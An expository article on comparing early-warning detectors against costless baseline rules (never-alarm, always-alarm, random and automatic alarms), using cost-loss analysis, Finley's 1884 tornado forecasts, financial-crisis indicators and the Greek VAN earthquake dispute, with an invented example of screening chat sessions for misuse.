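# Costless baseline alarm rules for evaluating early-warning detectors

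## What an alarm rule is and how it is scored

A costless baseline alarm rule is a warning rule that anyone can apply without a new instrument, model or training. Two examples are "raise an alarm after every strong earthquake" and "flag every message that contains a word on this list." These rules are crude, and hardly anyone proposes them as good warning systems, but they are useful for comparison. Anyone who asks others to pay for or rely on a new detector should be able to show that it does better than a rule they could have used for free.

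The comparison is needed because a count of successes can be misleading. Harm often comes in clusters or under conditions that anyone can see, so a rule that merely reacts to those conditions will be right fairly often, and an expensive detector that responds to nothing else will be right about as often. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, illustrate this with rain. Predicting that tomorrow will be wet or dry according to whether today is works pretty well, and a meteorologist's forecasts have little value if they cannot beat that rule. Weather forecasters and seismologists worked out this practice through debate, and it is now relevant to software that monitors language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) for misuse.

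### Alarms and their outcomes

A detector is anything that takes in evidence about a case and either raises an alarm or stays silent, such as a blood test, an instrument with a written procedure for reading it, or a program that scans messages. Many detectors first produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A trigger is an event or condition that is easy to observe and after which harm is more likely than usual. For example, a strong earthquake is a trigger because more earthquakes tend to follow it.

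An alarm needs limits, usually a time window and often a place. Luen and Stark describe an earthquake alarm as a region of space, time and magnitude. In their trial, each alarm covered the area within 50 km of the epicentre of the earthquake that set it off, lasted 21 days, and applied only to shocks above a chosen magnitude. Without such limits nobody can score an alarm, because an earthquake will eventually happen somewhere.

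One alarm window may contain several earthquakes, so the share of alarms that come true differs from the share of earthquakes that fall inside an alarm. Windows can also overlap. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, examined a list of 29 Greek earthquake alarms from a period of 1,065 days. At 22 days each, the alarms add up to 60% of the period, but because some overlapped, they covered 42% of it.

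Separate cases, such as patients, days or visits to a website, are easier to count. Each case falls into one of four boxes:

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The last box has several names. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calls it a correct rejection, and *Contingency Table*, a Newcastle University teaching note on flood warnings, uses "correct negatives".

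### The measures

Five numbers follow from the four boxes:

- Base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases. This is the share of cases in which the harm occurs, whatever the detector does.
- Recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of alarms that concern real harm.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences), the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
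- Alarm volume = (hits + false alarms) ÷ all cases, the share of cases under alarm.

Authors use different denominators for the false-alarm rate. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, training material for weather forecasters, divides by the number of cases in which nothing happened, as above. Luen and Stark divide by the number of alarms, which gives one minus the precision when each alarm concerns a single case. When harm is rare, the two versions can differ nearly a hundredfold for the same rule, as the example below shows.

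Alarm volume matters most where there are no separate cases to count. We can measure how long a fault spent under alarm during a quiet period, but we cannot count correct non-alarms because the period does not divide naturally into cases. Molchan (1997), in *Earthquake Prediction as a Decision-making Problem*, therefore starts from just two numbers, the share of earthquakes missed and the share of time under alarm.

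None of these measures is safe to use alone. A rule that always raises an alarm has perfect recall, and a rule that raises one alarm a year, for the most obvious case, may have perfect precision while missing every other case. Molchan found the same weakness in a measure that some seismologists had used, recall divided by the share of time under alarm. The strategy of never raising an alarm scores best on it.

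Plain accuracy, the share of cases that end as a hit or a correct silence, is no better. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the illness, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by declaring every patient low-risk.

For detectors that produce a score, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

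McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove an equivalent form that is easier to connect with alarms. The AUROC is one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at the score of each harmful case in turn. The base rate does not affect this value, which makes it convenient for comparing models but less helpful for deciding whether to use one. Among 100,000 cases of which nearly all are harmless, even an AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, about 1,000 harmless cases score higher than a harmful one. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

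### Four rules that need no detector

The never-alarm rule raises no alarm in any case, and the always-alarm rule raises one in every case, whatever the evidence. Molchan calls them the strategies of the optimist and the total pessimist, and in medicine Van Calster and colleagues call them "treat none" and "treat all". Either can be sensible. Most people never prepare for a meteorite strike, and many drivers fasten their seat belt on every trip.

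Random alarms come up by chance at a set rate. If the rate is 10%, they will cover about 10% of the harmful cases and about 10% of the harmless ones, so recall, false-alarm rate and alarm volume all come out equal. A detector has to beat this to contain any information at all. (One that does reliably worse than chance also contains information. As Molchan notes, every strategy has an opposite, with alarm and silence swapped.)

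The automatic alarm rule raises an alarm after every trigger and at no other time. It is usually the hardest of the four to beat because it is the only one that uses evidence. The name comes from earthquake prediction, where the trigger is an earlier earthquake. In a variant, the semi-automatic alarm, the user flips a biased coin after each trigger to decide whether to raise an alarm. The coin adds no skill, but it reduces the number of alarms so that the user can compare the rule with a detector that raises fewer of them.

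All of these rules are costless in the sense that building them adds no expense, because they use only what people already observe. Kagan matched the number of successes of an earthquake prediction method by raising an alarm after each earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. One of his points was that this took no additional electrical measurements, which the method under test did require. Responding to alarms can still be expensive, because someone has to evacuate the building, treat the patient or read the flagged message, and a rule that raises alarms constantly can be ruinously expensive to follow.

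### An example with 100,000 sessions

Suppose an online service handles 100,000 sessions in a month, and in 20 of them a user does something harmful. The base rate is 0.02%. The service already logs what users type. A keyword trigger fires in 1,000 sessions, and 16 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. The automatic alarm sends all 1,000 to a human reviewer. A company then offers a detector that raises an alarm in only 300 sessions and catches 14 of the harmful ones. (The figures are invented.)

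| | Automatic alarm on keywords | Proposed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 14 |
| Misses | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | 984 | 286 |
| Correct silences | 98,996 | 99,694 |
| Recall | 80% | 70% |
| Precision | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.98% | 0.29% |
| Alarm volume | 1% | 0.3% |

The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless sessions, which is 0.98% for the keyword rule. Dividing by the number of alarms instead would give 98.4%. Accuracy is useless here because the never-alarm rule, which catches nothing, scores highest at 99.98%, compared with 99.71% for the detector and 99.01% for the keyword rule.

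Both rules are far better than chance. Random alarms in 300 sessions would catch 0.06 harmful ones on average, while the detector caught 14. But beating chance is a very weak test, since the keyword list does it easily too.

The semi-automatic alarm gives a closer comparison. Luen and Stark recommend holding either the number of alarms or the share of harm caught equal and comparing the other. If the coin keeps 30% of the keyword alarms, the reviewer again gets about 300 sessions, of which 4.8 are harmful on average. If it keeps 87.5%, the rule catches 14 harmful sessions on average, the same as the detector, but raises 875 alarms. So the detector picks out harmful sessions better than a randomly thinned keyword list.

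The choice between the detector and the full keyword list remains. One has better precision and the other has better recall, and the table does not show which matters more.

### Adding the costs

Costs can settle it. Let each alarm cost C to act on, let each miss cost L, and assume for now that acting on an alarm fully averts the loss. Then

total cost = C × (hits + false alarms) + L × misses.

Stephenson writes the same thing in terms of rates, which is handy when the number of cases is not yet known. With base rate b, recall R and false-alarm rate F, the expected cost per case is

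C × [b × R + (1 − b) × F] + L × b × (1 − R).

The total cost is the cost of all alarms, both justified and false, plus the cost of the misses. The choice between rules depends on the cost-loss ratio, C/L.

In the example, let each alarm cost 1 unit, the cost of one review, and let L be the damage from one missed session in the same units. The never-alarm rule costs 20L because it misses all 20. The total cost is 1,000 + 4L for the automatic alarm, 300 + 6L for the detector, and 100,000 for the always-alarm rule.

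| Loss per miss (L) | Never | Detector | Automatic | Always | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 360 | 1,040 | 100,000 | Never |
| 50 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 100,000 | Detector |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 100,000 | Detector |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 6,300 | 5,000 | 100,000 | Automatic |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,300 | 201,000 | 100,000 | Always |

The best choice changes at the values of L where two options have equal totals. The detector has a lower total than silence once L exceeds about 21, where 300 + 6L = 20L. The automatic alarm, a keyword list, has a lower total than the detector once L exceeds 350, where 1,000 + 4L = 300 + 6L. Reviewing everything has the lowest total once L exceeds 24,750, where 1,000 + 4L = 100,000. The detector is therefore the best choice for L between about 21 and 350, and the keyword list is the best choice between 350 and 24,750.

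Each boundary is the average number of extra reviews needed to find one more harmful session. The detector's 300 reviews find 14 harmful sessions, or about 21 reviews for each. Moving from the detector to the keyword list takes 700 more reviews and finds 2 more harmful sessions, or 350 reviews for each. Reviewing the remaining 99,000 sessions would find the last 4, or 24,750 reviews for each. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful session.

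*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for minimizing expected expense, which is to act when the probability of harm is greater than C/L. After an alarm from the detector, that probability is the detector's precision, 4.7%, so acting has a lower expected expense than not acting when L is more than about 21 times C. After a keyword alarm, the probability is 1.6%, so L must be more than 62.5 times C.

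The expected cost of random alarms always lies between the cost of never acting and the cost of always acting, so one of those two is at least as cheap. Similarly, the semi-automatic alarm is a mixture of the automatic alarm and silence, so its expected cost is never lower than that of the cheaper of the two. It can still help measure a detector's skill.

The figures so far assume that the detector is free to run. If it costs 500 a month in computing and licence fees, on top of the reviews, its total cost becomes 800 + 6L. It is then cheaper than silence only when L is above about 57, and the automatic alarm becomes cheaper than the detector when L is above 100. The range of L in which the detector is cheapest has shrunk from 21 to 350 down to 57 to 100, although the detector is as accurate as before. At a running cost of 575 a month, there is no value of L at which it is cheapest. Spreading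 the fee over more sessions can restore the range. If the same 500 covered a million sessions with the same proportions, it would come to 50 per 100,000, and the detector would be cheapest when L is between 25 and 325.

It is generous to assume that an alarm fully averts the loss. If acting on an alarm prevented only half of the damage, every boundary in the example without the running fee would double, from 21 to about 43, from 350 to about 700, and from 24,750 to about 49,500, but the order of the rules would stay the same.

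Reviewer fatigue is a harder problem. Someone who has read 984 harmless sessions to find 16 harmful ones may start to skim, which lowers recall in practice in a way the formula doesn't account for. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a penalty for this kind of lost trust. A similar penalty would favour the detector here, since it raises fewer false alarms.

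Average loss can also hide how large the losses are in the worst months. Stephenson considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of one in ten. For one plausible forecasting system, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% is best for limiting losses in a very bad month. A user who could not survive one catastrophic month therefore has reason to accept many more false alarms than the expected-cost formula implies.

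A detector's savings are measured against a baseline. According to a forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a person who has no forecast and knows only how often the event happens would either always act or never act, whichever is cheaper. Gerlee and colleagues use a baseline of this kind in their score, which divides the saving over the baseline by the saving that a perfect forecast would bring. A score of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and 1 means the detector does as well as a perfect forecast.

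In the example with L = 1,000 (again with no running fee), never acting costs 20,000 and perfect foresight would cost 20. The detector costs 6,300 and scores 0.69, but the keyword list scores 0.75. A buyer who compared the detector only with never acting and with reviewing everything would have bought it, and would have paid more each month than with the keyword list they already had. At L = 50, buying the detector would have been a good choice. Which trivial rule is a fair comparison for a given detector, and at what costs?

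## Tornado forecasts and the cost of acting, 1884 to 2013

Forecasters were already arguing about fair comparisons in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which issued the country's weather forecasts at the time, ran an experiment in predicting tornadoes. Twice a day he used a weather map to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States would be favourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pools the results for March to May into one table and, like Finley, counts "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none.

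| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% for the whole table (28 + 2,680 out of 2,803). Within two months, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert had found the flaw in this measure. The never-alarm rule, which forecasts "no tornado" every time, would have scored higher, with 2,752 correct forecasts out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

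Gilbert traced the problem to the assumption that forecasting a tornado is as hard as forecasting its absence. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8% of occasions, so nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were easy forecasts of no tornado. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, each alarm that comes true adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one. A forecaster's alarms are therefore more accurate than never forecasting a tornado only if more than half of them come true, and 28% of Finley's did.

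The share of alarms that came true varied widely around that 28%. In March, 6 of Finley's 43 alarms came true. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 out of 10 did, and his accuracy, the measure he used himself, was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never forecasting a tornado. Ten alarms are too few to prove much, however.

### Three new scores

Gilbert first left the correct silences out altogether. He divided the hits by all occasions on which someone forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Then he allowed for luck. Someone who scattered 100 alarms at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from both parts of the fraction:

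(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

Random alarms score 0 on average, and so do the always-alarm and never-alarm rules. A perfect forecaster scores 1.

In November the logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different route. He asked what mixture of perfect knowledge and blind guessing would produce the same table. Suppose that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts, and that someone who calls a tornado at random with probability q makes the rest. The chance of an alarm is then i + (1 − i) × q when a tornado is coming and (1 − i) × q when none is. The difference between the two is i, so Peirce's score is simply recall minus the false-alarm rate:

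28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

Finley's results look like those of someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and otherwise forecast a tornado about one time in 18.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third score that winter. He multiplied precision by recall, which gives 0.154, and got 0.142 after removing the part due to chance. He calculated that 92% of Finley's success in forecasting tornadoes was skill, but only 15% of his success in forecasting their absence. The corrected score also reaches 1 if every forecast is wrong. In a later paper, Doolittle credited Finley with a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness" of plain percentages.

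The same forecasts score 0.216, 0.523 or 0.142 because each formula weighs the errors differently. If Finley had raised another 72 alarms, all of them false, his precision would have fallen from 28% to 16% and Gilbert's score from 0.216 to 0.13, but Peirce's score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50. CAWCR's teaching page *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* explains that when events are rare, correct silences dominate the denominator of the false-alarm rate, so Peirce's score ends up close to recall.

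Later meteorologists reinvented most of these measures under new names. Gilbert's first ratio became the "threat score" in 1949 and the "critical success index" in 1975, and Peirce's score became the "true skill statistic" in 1987. In 1893, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought the search for one perfect number was misguided, and compared it to putting a number on the value of a person or a nation.

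### Climatology, persistence and skill

Meteorologists now use the word "skill" for accuracy relative to some reference forecast. The usual formula is

skill score = (score of the forecasts − score of the reference) ÷ (perfect score − score of the reference).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the reference scores 0, and one who does worse than the reference gets a negative score. The choice of reference can change whether the score is positive or negative. Random alarms at Finley's rate would have been right 94.7% of the time, so his 96.6% accuracy gives a skill score of 0.36 against that reference. Doolittle worked out this version, now called the Heidke skill score, in 1888. Against the never-alarm rule, Finley's score is (2,708 − 2,752) ÷ (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86.

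Besides chance, Murphy lists two common references, climatology and persistence. Climatology is the long-run base rate. A forecaster using it would give a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every occasion, or always say no if the forecast had to be yes or no. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued for this reference in 1889. He wrote that people ought to know their local climate, so forecasts become valuable only when they do better than well-known facts about it.

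Clayton also objected that Gilbert took the base rate from the test period. Nobody knew in March 1884 that tornadoes would occur on 51 of 2,803 occasions that spring. Murphy agrees that using this rate makes the reference too strong, since a forecaster who correctly anticipates an unusual season gets no credit for it.

Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. Used as an alarm, it warns of an event tomorrow whenever the event happens today. In an invented example, it rains on 30% of days, and another rainy day follows 60% of the time. Forecasting a dry day every time, the climatology baseline, is right 70% of the time. Persistence is wrong only when the weather changes, on 24% of days, so it is right 76% of the time. A forecaster who is right 82% of the time has a skill score of 0.40 against climatology but only 0.25 against persistence.

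Persistence is a poor rule for rare, isolated events. It is more accurate than never raising an alarm only if more than half of the events are immediately followed by another, which is unlikely for tornadoes.

In 1887 a critic named Hazen contrasted about 50 special days, when tornadoes were very likely, with an ordinary day of the year. If anyone with a weather map could recognise those days, then "forecast a tornado on every special day" was an available baseline rule, and possibly a much harder one to beat than chance or never forecasting a tornado. None of the scores from the 1880s compare Finley's forecasts with such a rule, and his pooled table can't show whether they would have beaten it.

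### When a forecast is worth heeding

Some of Finley's contemporaries doubted that accuracy was the right way to judge forecasts. In 1890 Nichols wrote that a weather service should be judged by its value to the community. He wanted to compare what people gain by following its forecasts with what they would gain by relying on experience and the look of the sky. He also saw that a destructive event justifies a warning at a lower probability than ordinary rain does.

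Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the model that makes this exact. The model dates from the 1920s, and Richardson applied it at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It also shows why a user should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost-loss ratio. If the event has probability p on a given occasion, acting costs C whether or not the event occurs, and doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C < p × L, or equivalently when p > C/L.

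Someone who knows only the base rate, b, will either always act, at an average cost of C, or never act, at an average cost of b × L. The smaller of these is the baseline a forecast has to beat. A perfect forecast would still cost b × C, because the user has to protect against the events that do come. Richardson's relative economic value, a skill score based on money rather than accuracy, is a forecast's saving over the baseline as a share of what a perfect forecast would save.

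For Finley's 2,803 occasions, never acting costs 51L and always acting costs 2,803C. Following the forecasts, with their 100 alarms and 23 misses, costs 100C + 23L. That is less than never acting if C/L is below 0.28, and less than always acting if C/L is above 23/2,703, or about 0.0085.

The two limits are the probabilities of a tornado after each kind of forecast, which were 28% when Finley forecast a tornado and 0.85% when he forecast none. A user whose cost-loss ratio lies between these figures should act only on his alarms. The forecasts make no difference to other users, who should never act if their ratio is above 28%, even after an alarm, and should always act if it is below 0.85%, even without one.

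The next table gives the total costs, in units of one unprotected loss L.

| C/L | Never act | Always act | Follow Finley | Perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 51.0 | 14.0 | 23.5 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| 0.018 (the base rate) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 51.0 | 140.2 | 28.0 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.125 | 51.0 | 350.4 | 35.5 | 6.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 1,401.5 | 73.0 | 25.5 | −0.86 |

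The forecasts are most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. The two constant rules then cost the same, so a user without a forecast has no reason to prefer either. Richardson shows that this maximum value always equals Peirce's score, which is 0.52 here.

The last row shows why Finley lost on accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, his relative value is −0.86, exactly his skill score against the never-alarm rule. The two match because a false alarm and a miss add the same cost at this ratio. A false alarm wastes C, and a miss adds L − C, because it costs L where a hit would have cost C. These amounts are equal only when C is half of L, so only then does counting correct forecasts rank the rules by cost. Accuracy gives an unnecessary hour in the cellar the same weight as a tornado that arrives without warning, so a forecaster can lose on accuracy and still be well worth heeding.

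Real cost-loss ratios tend to be far below 0.5. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. None of these estimates is for tornadoes, but all fall within the range where forecasts as good as Finley's would have been useful.

The calculation treats each 1884 district as one user, which suits somebody who bears the whole district's losses, such as a relief service. It suits a single household less well, because most tornadoes in the district will miss it. If a tornado struck one household in 1,000, both limits would be 1,000 times lower for each household, and only very cheap precautions would make sense. Another critic, Curtis, raised a similar concern in 1887, noting that a larger warning area includes more tornadoes but may be less useful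 if it alarms many people for each one it helps. He proposed replacing the fixed districts with a rectangle of 400 by 600 miles that forecasters would move each day.

Another drawback of yes-or-no forecasts is that the forecaster picks one threshold for everybody. In Richardson's example, an ECMWF forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but gave no value to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. When ECMWF issued probabilities instead, each user could act at the threshold that suited them, and a much wider range of users benefited.

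A single summary score can still mislead. For heavy rain with a base rate of 2%, close to that of Finley's tornadoes, ECMWF's probability forecasts had a maximum relative value of about 0.6. Their Brier skill score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was only 0.06. Richardson explains that the Brier score averages the value over users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. Most of those users have ratios so high that they would hardly ever act on a warning of such a rare event.

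All these values are also calculated in hindsight. In practice, a user has to choose a threshold from past results and apply it to new forecasts. CAWCR warns that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or the past sample was too small, and 28 hits would be a small sample.

### Warnings of financial crises

Economists have a similar problem with financial crises, which are rare and very expensive. In *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (2009), Alessi and Detken looked for warning signs of booms in share and property prices that end in a serious slowdown. The journal version, *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, appeared in 2011. They tested 89 indicators, such as credit, money supply and interest rates, on 18 rich countries. An indicator gave a signal when it rose above a chosen percentile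 of its own history, and the signal was right if a costly boom began within six quarters.

Earlier researchers had mostly used the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by recall. They considered an indicator useful if the ratio was below 1. Random alarms score exactly 1, so this asks only whether an indicator is better than chance. Alessi and Detken wanted a tougher test. They gave missed booms a weight θ (theta) between 0 and 1 and false alarms the remaining weight, 1 − θ. With recall R and false-alarm rate F,

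weighted error = θ × (1 − R) + (1 − θ) × F

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − weighted error.

The term min(θ, 1 − θ) is the weighted error of the better constant rule. A central bank that never signals misses every boom and has an error of θ, while one that always signals has a false-alarm rate of 1 and an error of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful if its error is lower than both.

Their best indicator at equal weights was the global credit gap, which measures how far private credit has grown above its trend relative to the size of the economy. It signalled in 82% of the quarters that preceded a costly boom and in 32% of the others. The weighted error is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25, and the usefulness is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, half of what a perfect indicator would achieve. (At equal weights, usefulness is always half of Peirce's score.)

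With unequal weights the gains nearly vanished. The best indicator had a usefulness of 0.03 at θ = 0.2, where false alarms matter most, and 0.07 at θ = 0.8. Some indicators at θ = 0.2 had noise-to-signal ratios as low as 0.12, which is excellent by the old standard and far better than chance, but they were hardly better than never raising an alarm.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic. Alessi and Detken calculated trends using only past data, but they chose the best percentile after seeing which booms had turned out badly, and they had only 24 costly booms to work with. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) found that thresholds tuned this way tend to fit noise in past data and do worse on new data. It recommends setting the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences alone, which amounts to the cost-loss rule if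 the model produces sound probabilities.

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, changed the usefulness measure in three ways. He included the base rates of crises and calm periods, expressed the result as a share of the greatest possible usefulness, and allowed some observations to count more than others, for instance because they concern a more important economy. Leaving aside the extra weights for particular observations, Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, give the formula in a form equivalent to this, where b is the base rate and μ (mu) is the weight of a missed crisis:

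weighted error = μ × b × (1 − R) + (1 − μ) × (1 − b) × F

usefulness = min(μ × b, (1 − μ) × (1 − b)) − weighted error.

Dividing the usefulness by the "min" term gives the relative usefulness, which is 1 for a perfect model.

The base rates are there because policymakers bear the consequences of individual mistakes, while R and F are percentages of groups of very different sizes. In Finley's table, one percentage point of recall is about half a tornado, and one percentage point of false-alarm rate is about 28 false alarms. There were 54 times as many quiet occasions as tornadoes, so the seemingly neutral choice of θ = 0.5 counts one missed tornado as being as bad as 54 false alarms.

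Suppose a user considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and so gives it a weight of 0.8. With μ = 0.8 in Sarlin's formula, Finley's forecasts have a relative usefulness of 0.20, measured against never raising an alarm. With θ = 0.8 in Alessi and Detken's formula, the forecasts have a usefulness of −0.17, which means they do worse than always raising an alarm. The second calculation does not match the user's preference, because it makes a missed tornado 216 times as bad as a false alarm.

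Sarlin's relative usefulness is equivalent to Richardson's relative economic value. If acting costs C and prevents a loss L, a false alarm wastes C and a miss adds L − C. Scaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a miss the weight μ = 1 − C/L, and with this substitution the two formulas give the same number. A user with μ = 0.8 therefore has a cost-loss ratio of 0.2.

In a comment on *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) objected that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter, μ, and is hard to use for policy. They preferred to keep the simpler formula. They are right that the results are sensitive to μ. For Finley's forecasts, raising μ from 0.98 to 0.99 cuts the relative usefulness from 0.52 to 0.15. But it also roughly doubles the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, from 49 times to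 99 times, so the usefulness should change. Asking policymakers for this ratio directly would avoid expressing large differences in it as small changes in μ.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two formulas give the same threshold if the user converts one weight into the other. The conversion requires the base rate, however, so with either formula, a policymaker who wants θ to reflect the cost of individual mistakes has to estimate how common crises are.

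Both formulas compare a warning model only with the two constant rules. A complicated model should also beat a rule that signals whenever one published figure, such as the credit gap, is high. Holopainen and Sarlin included this kind of rule when they compared methods on data from 15 European countries and 15 banking crises. Newer techniques, such as neural networks, generally did better than conventional ones. Several differences in ranking were too small to be statistically significant, but combining several models still gave an advantage.

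## The dispute over Greek earthquake predictions, 1981 to 1996

In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Panayotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, reported that weak, low-frequency electric signals in the ground came before earthquakes in Greece. Their method, called VAN after their initials, recorded these signals with pairs of electrodes in the soil. They used the signals to estimate where an earthquake would strike and how strong it would be, and sent out their predictions by telegram. By 1984 the group was describing a "one-to-one correspondence" between signals and earthquakes.

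Some people greeted this as the solution to earthquake prediction. According to *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* (Mulargia and Gasperini, 1992), most seismologists doubted it because the group had released little information about the signals, had no convincing physical explanation for them, and allowed itself wide margins of error. For a time, the group received about 40% of Greek earthquake research funds without review by other scientists, according to *A Strange Experience in Greece*, part of a LibreTexts online textbook.

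The automatic alarm comes from the dispute over VAN's earthquake predictions. Gilbert had compared Finley's tornado forecasts with chance and with never raising an alarm, but a seismologist compared VAN's predictions with a simple rule that raises alarms in response to evidence.

### What counted as a success

A VAN prediction gave an earthquake's magnitude and its distance and direction from a station such as Athens. The direction was one of sixteen compass points (north-north-west, south-south-east and so on), so a position 300 km away was uncertain by about 60 km to either side. Mulargia and Gasperini found 29 usable predictions from 1987 to 1989, of which 20 offered two alternative places and magnitudes. They counted a prediction as correct if either alternative came true.

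They also found several sets of tolerances in the group's publications. An earthquake could be up to 30 km or up to 120 km away, and could follow within 11 days or within 22. Only 1 of the 29 predictions came true under the strict limits, compared with 28 under the loose ones. The 28 successes are less impressive given that the Greek catalogue for those three years lists 547 earthquakes of a size that some prediction allowed, or about one every two days.

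Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, argued that VAN was not yet ready for a proper evaluation. He held that a method that switches alarms on and off should come with a numerical description of the signals that set off an alarm and exact ranges of time, place and magnitude for the earthquake, and that VAN had neither. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996), in *Reply to "Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method"*, answered that they had published the tolerances before 1987 for all but three of 29 predictions. But early publication doesn't help much if the publications contain more than one set of tolerances and the choice among them comes later.

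The exchange was part of a debate in *Geophysical Research Letters*. Geller, who edited the debate, introduced it in *Debate on evaluation of the VAN Method* (1996). Luen and Stark later remarked that the participants could not even agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted.

### Earthquakes come in clusters

They did have to agree on what chance would produce, which depends on how earthquakes are spread over time. The simplest assumption is that earthquakes occur independently at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process, so an earthquake yesterday does not change the probability of one tomorrow.

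Real earthquakes cluster in time and place. A large one, called the main shock, almost always has aftershocks, which are smaller earthquakes nearby in the following days or weeks. Sometimes a smaller earthquake, called a foreshock, precedes the main shock, and sometimes several earthquakes of similar size come in a swarm. Nobody can tell these cases apart at the time. An earthquake of magnitude 5.5 looks like a main shock until a 6.0 follows at the same place. Seismologists then reclassify the first one as a foreshock.

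A forecaster can therefore easily do better than chance if chance is modeled as a Poisson process. Kagan pointed out that declaring an alarm after each strong earthquake is enough. Most of the hits will be aftershocks, but occasionally the later earthquake will be larger, and the forecaster will have predicted a main shock. This is the persistence forecast from meteorology, though it suits earthquakes much better than tornadoes.

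### The error diagram

A rule that keeps an alarm on half the time ought to catch more earthquakes than one that keeps it on for a week each year. To compare such rules, Molchan plotted each one as a point in a square. The horizontal axis is τ (tau), the share of time and space under alarm, and the vertical axis is n, the share of earthquakes missed. A perfect forecaster would have no misses and hardly any alarms, so its point would be close to the bottom left corner, (0, 0).

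The never-alarm rule is at the top left, (0, 1), and the always-alarm rule is at the bottom right, (1, 0). The always-alarm rule misses nothing, but nobody learns anything from it because the alarm is the same every day and everywhere.

Random alarms, whose recall equals their alarm volume on average, lie on the straight line between these corners:

n + τ = 1.

A rule shows skill if its point is below this diagonal, and 1 − n − τ measures how far below. When earthquakes are rare, τ nearly equals the false-alarm rate, so 1 − n − τ is almost exactly Peirce's 1884 score, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate.

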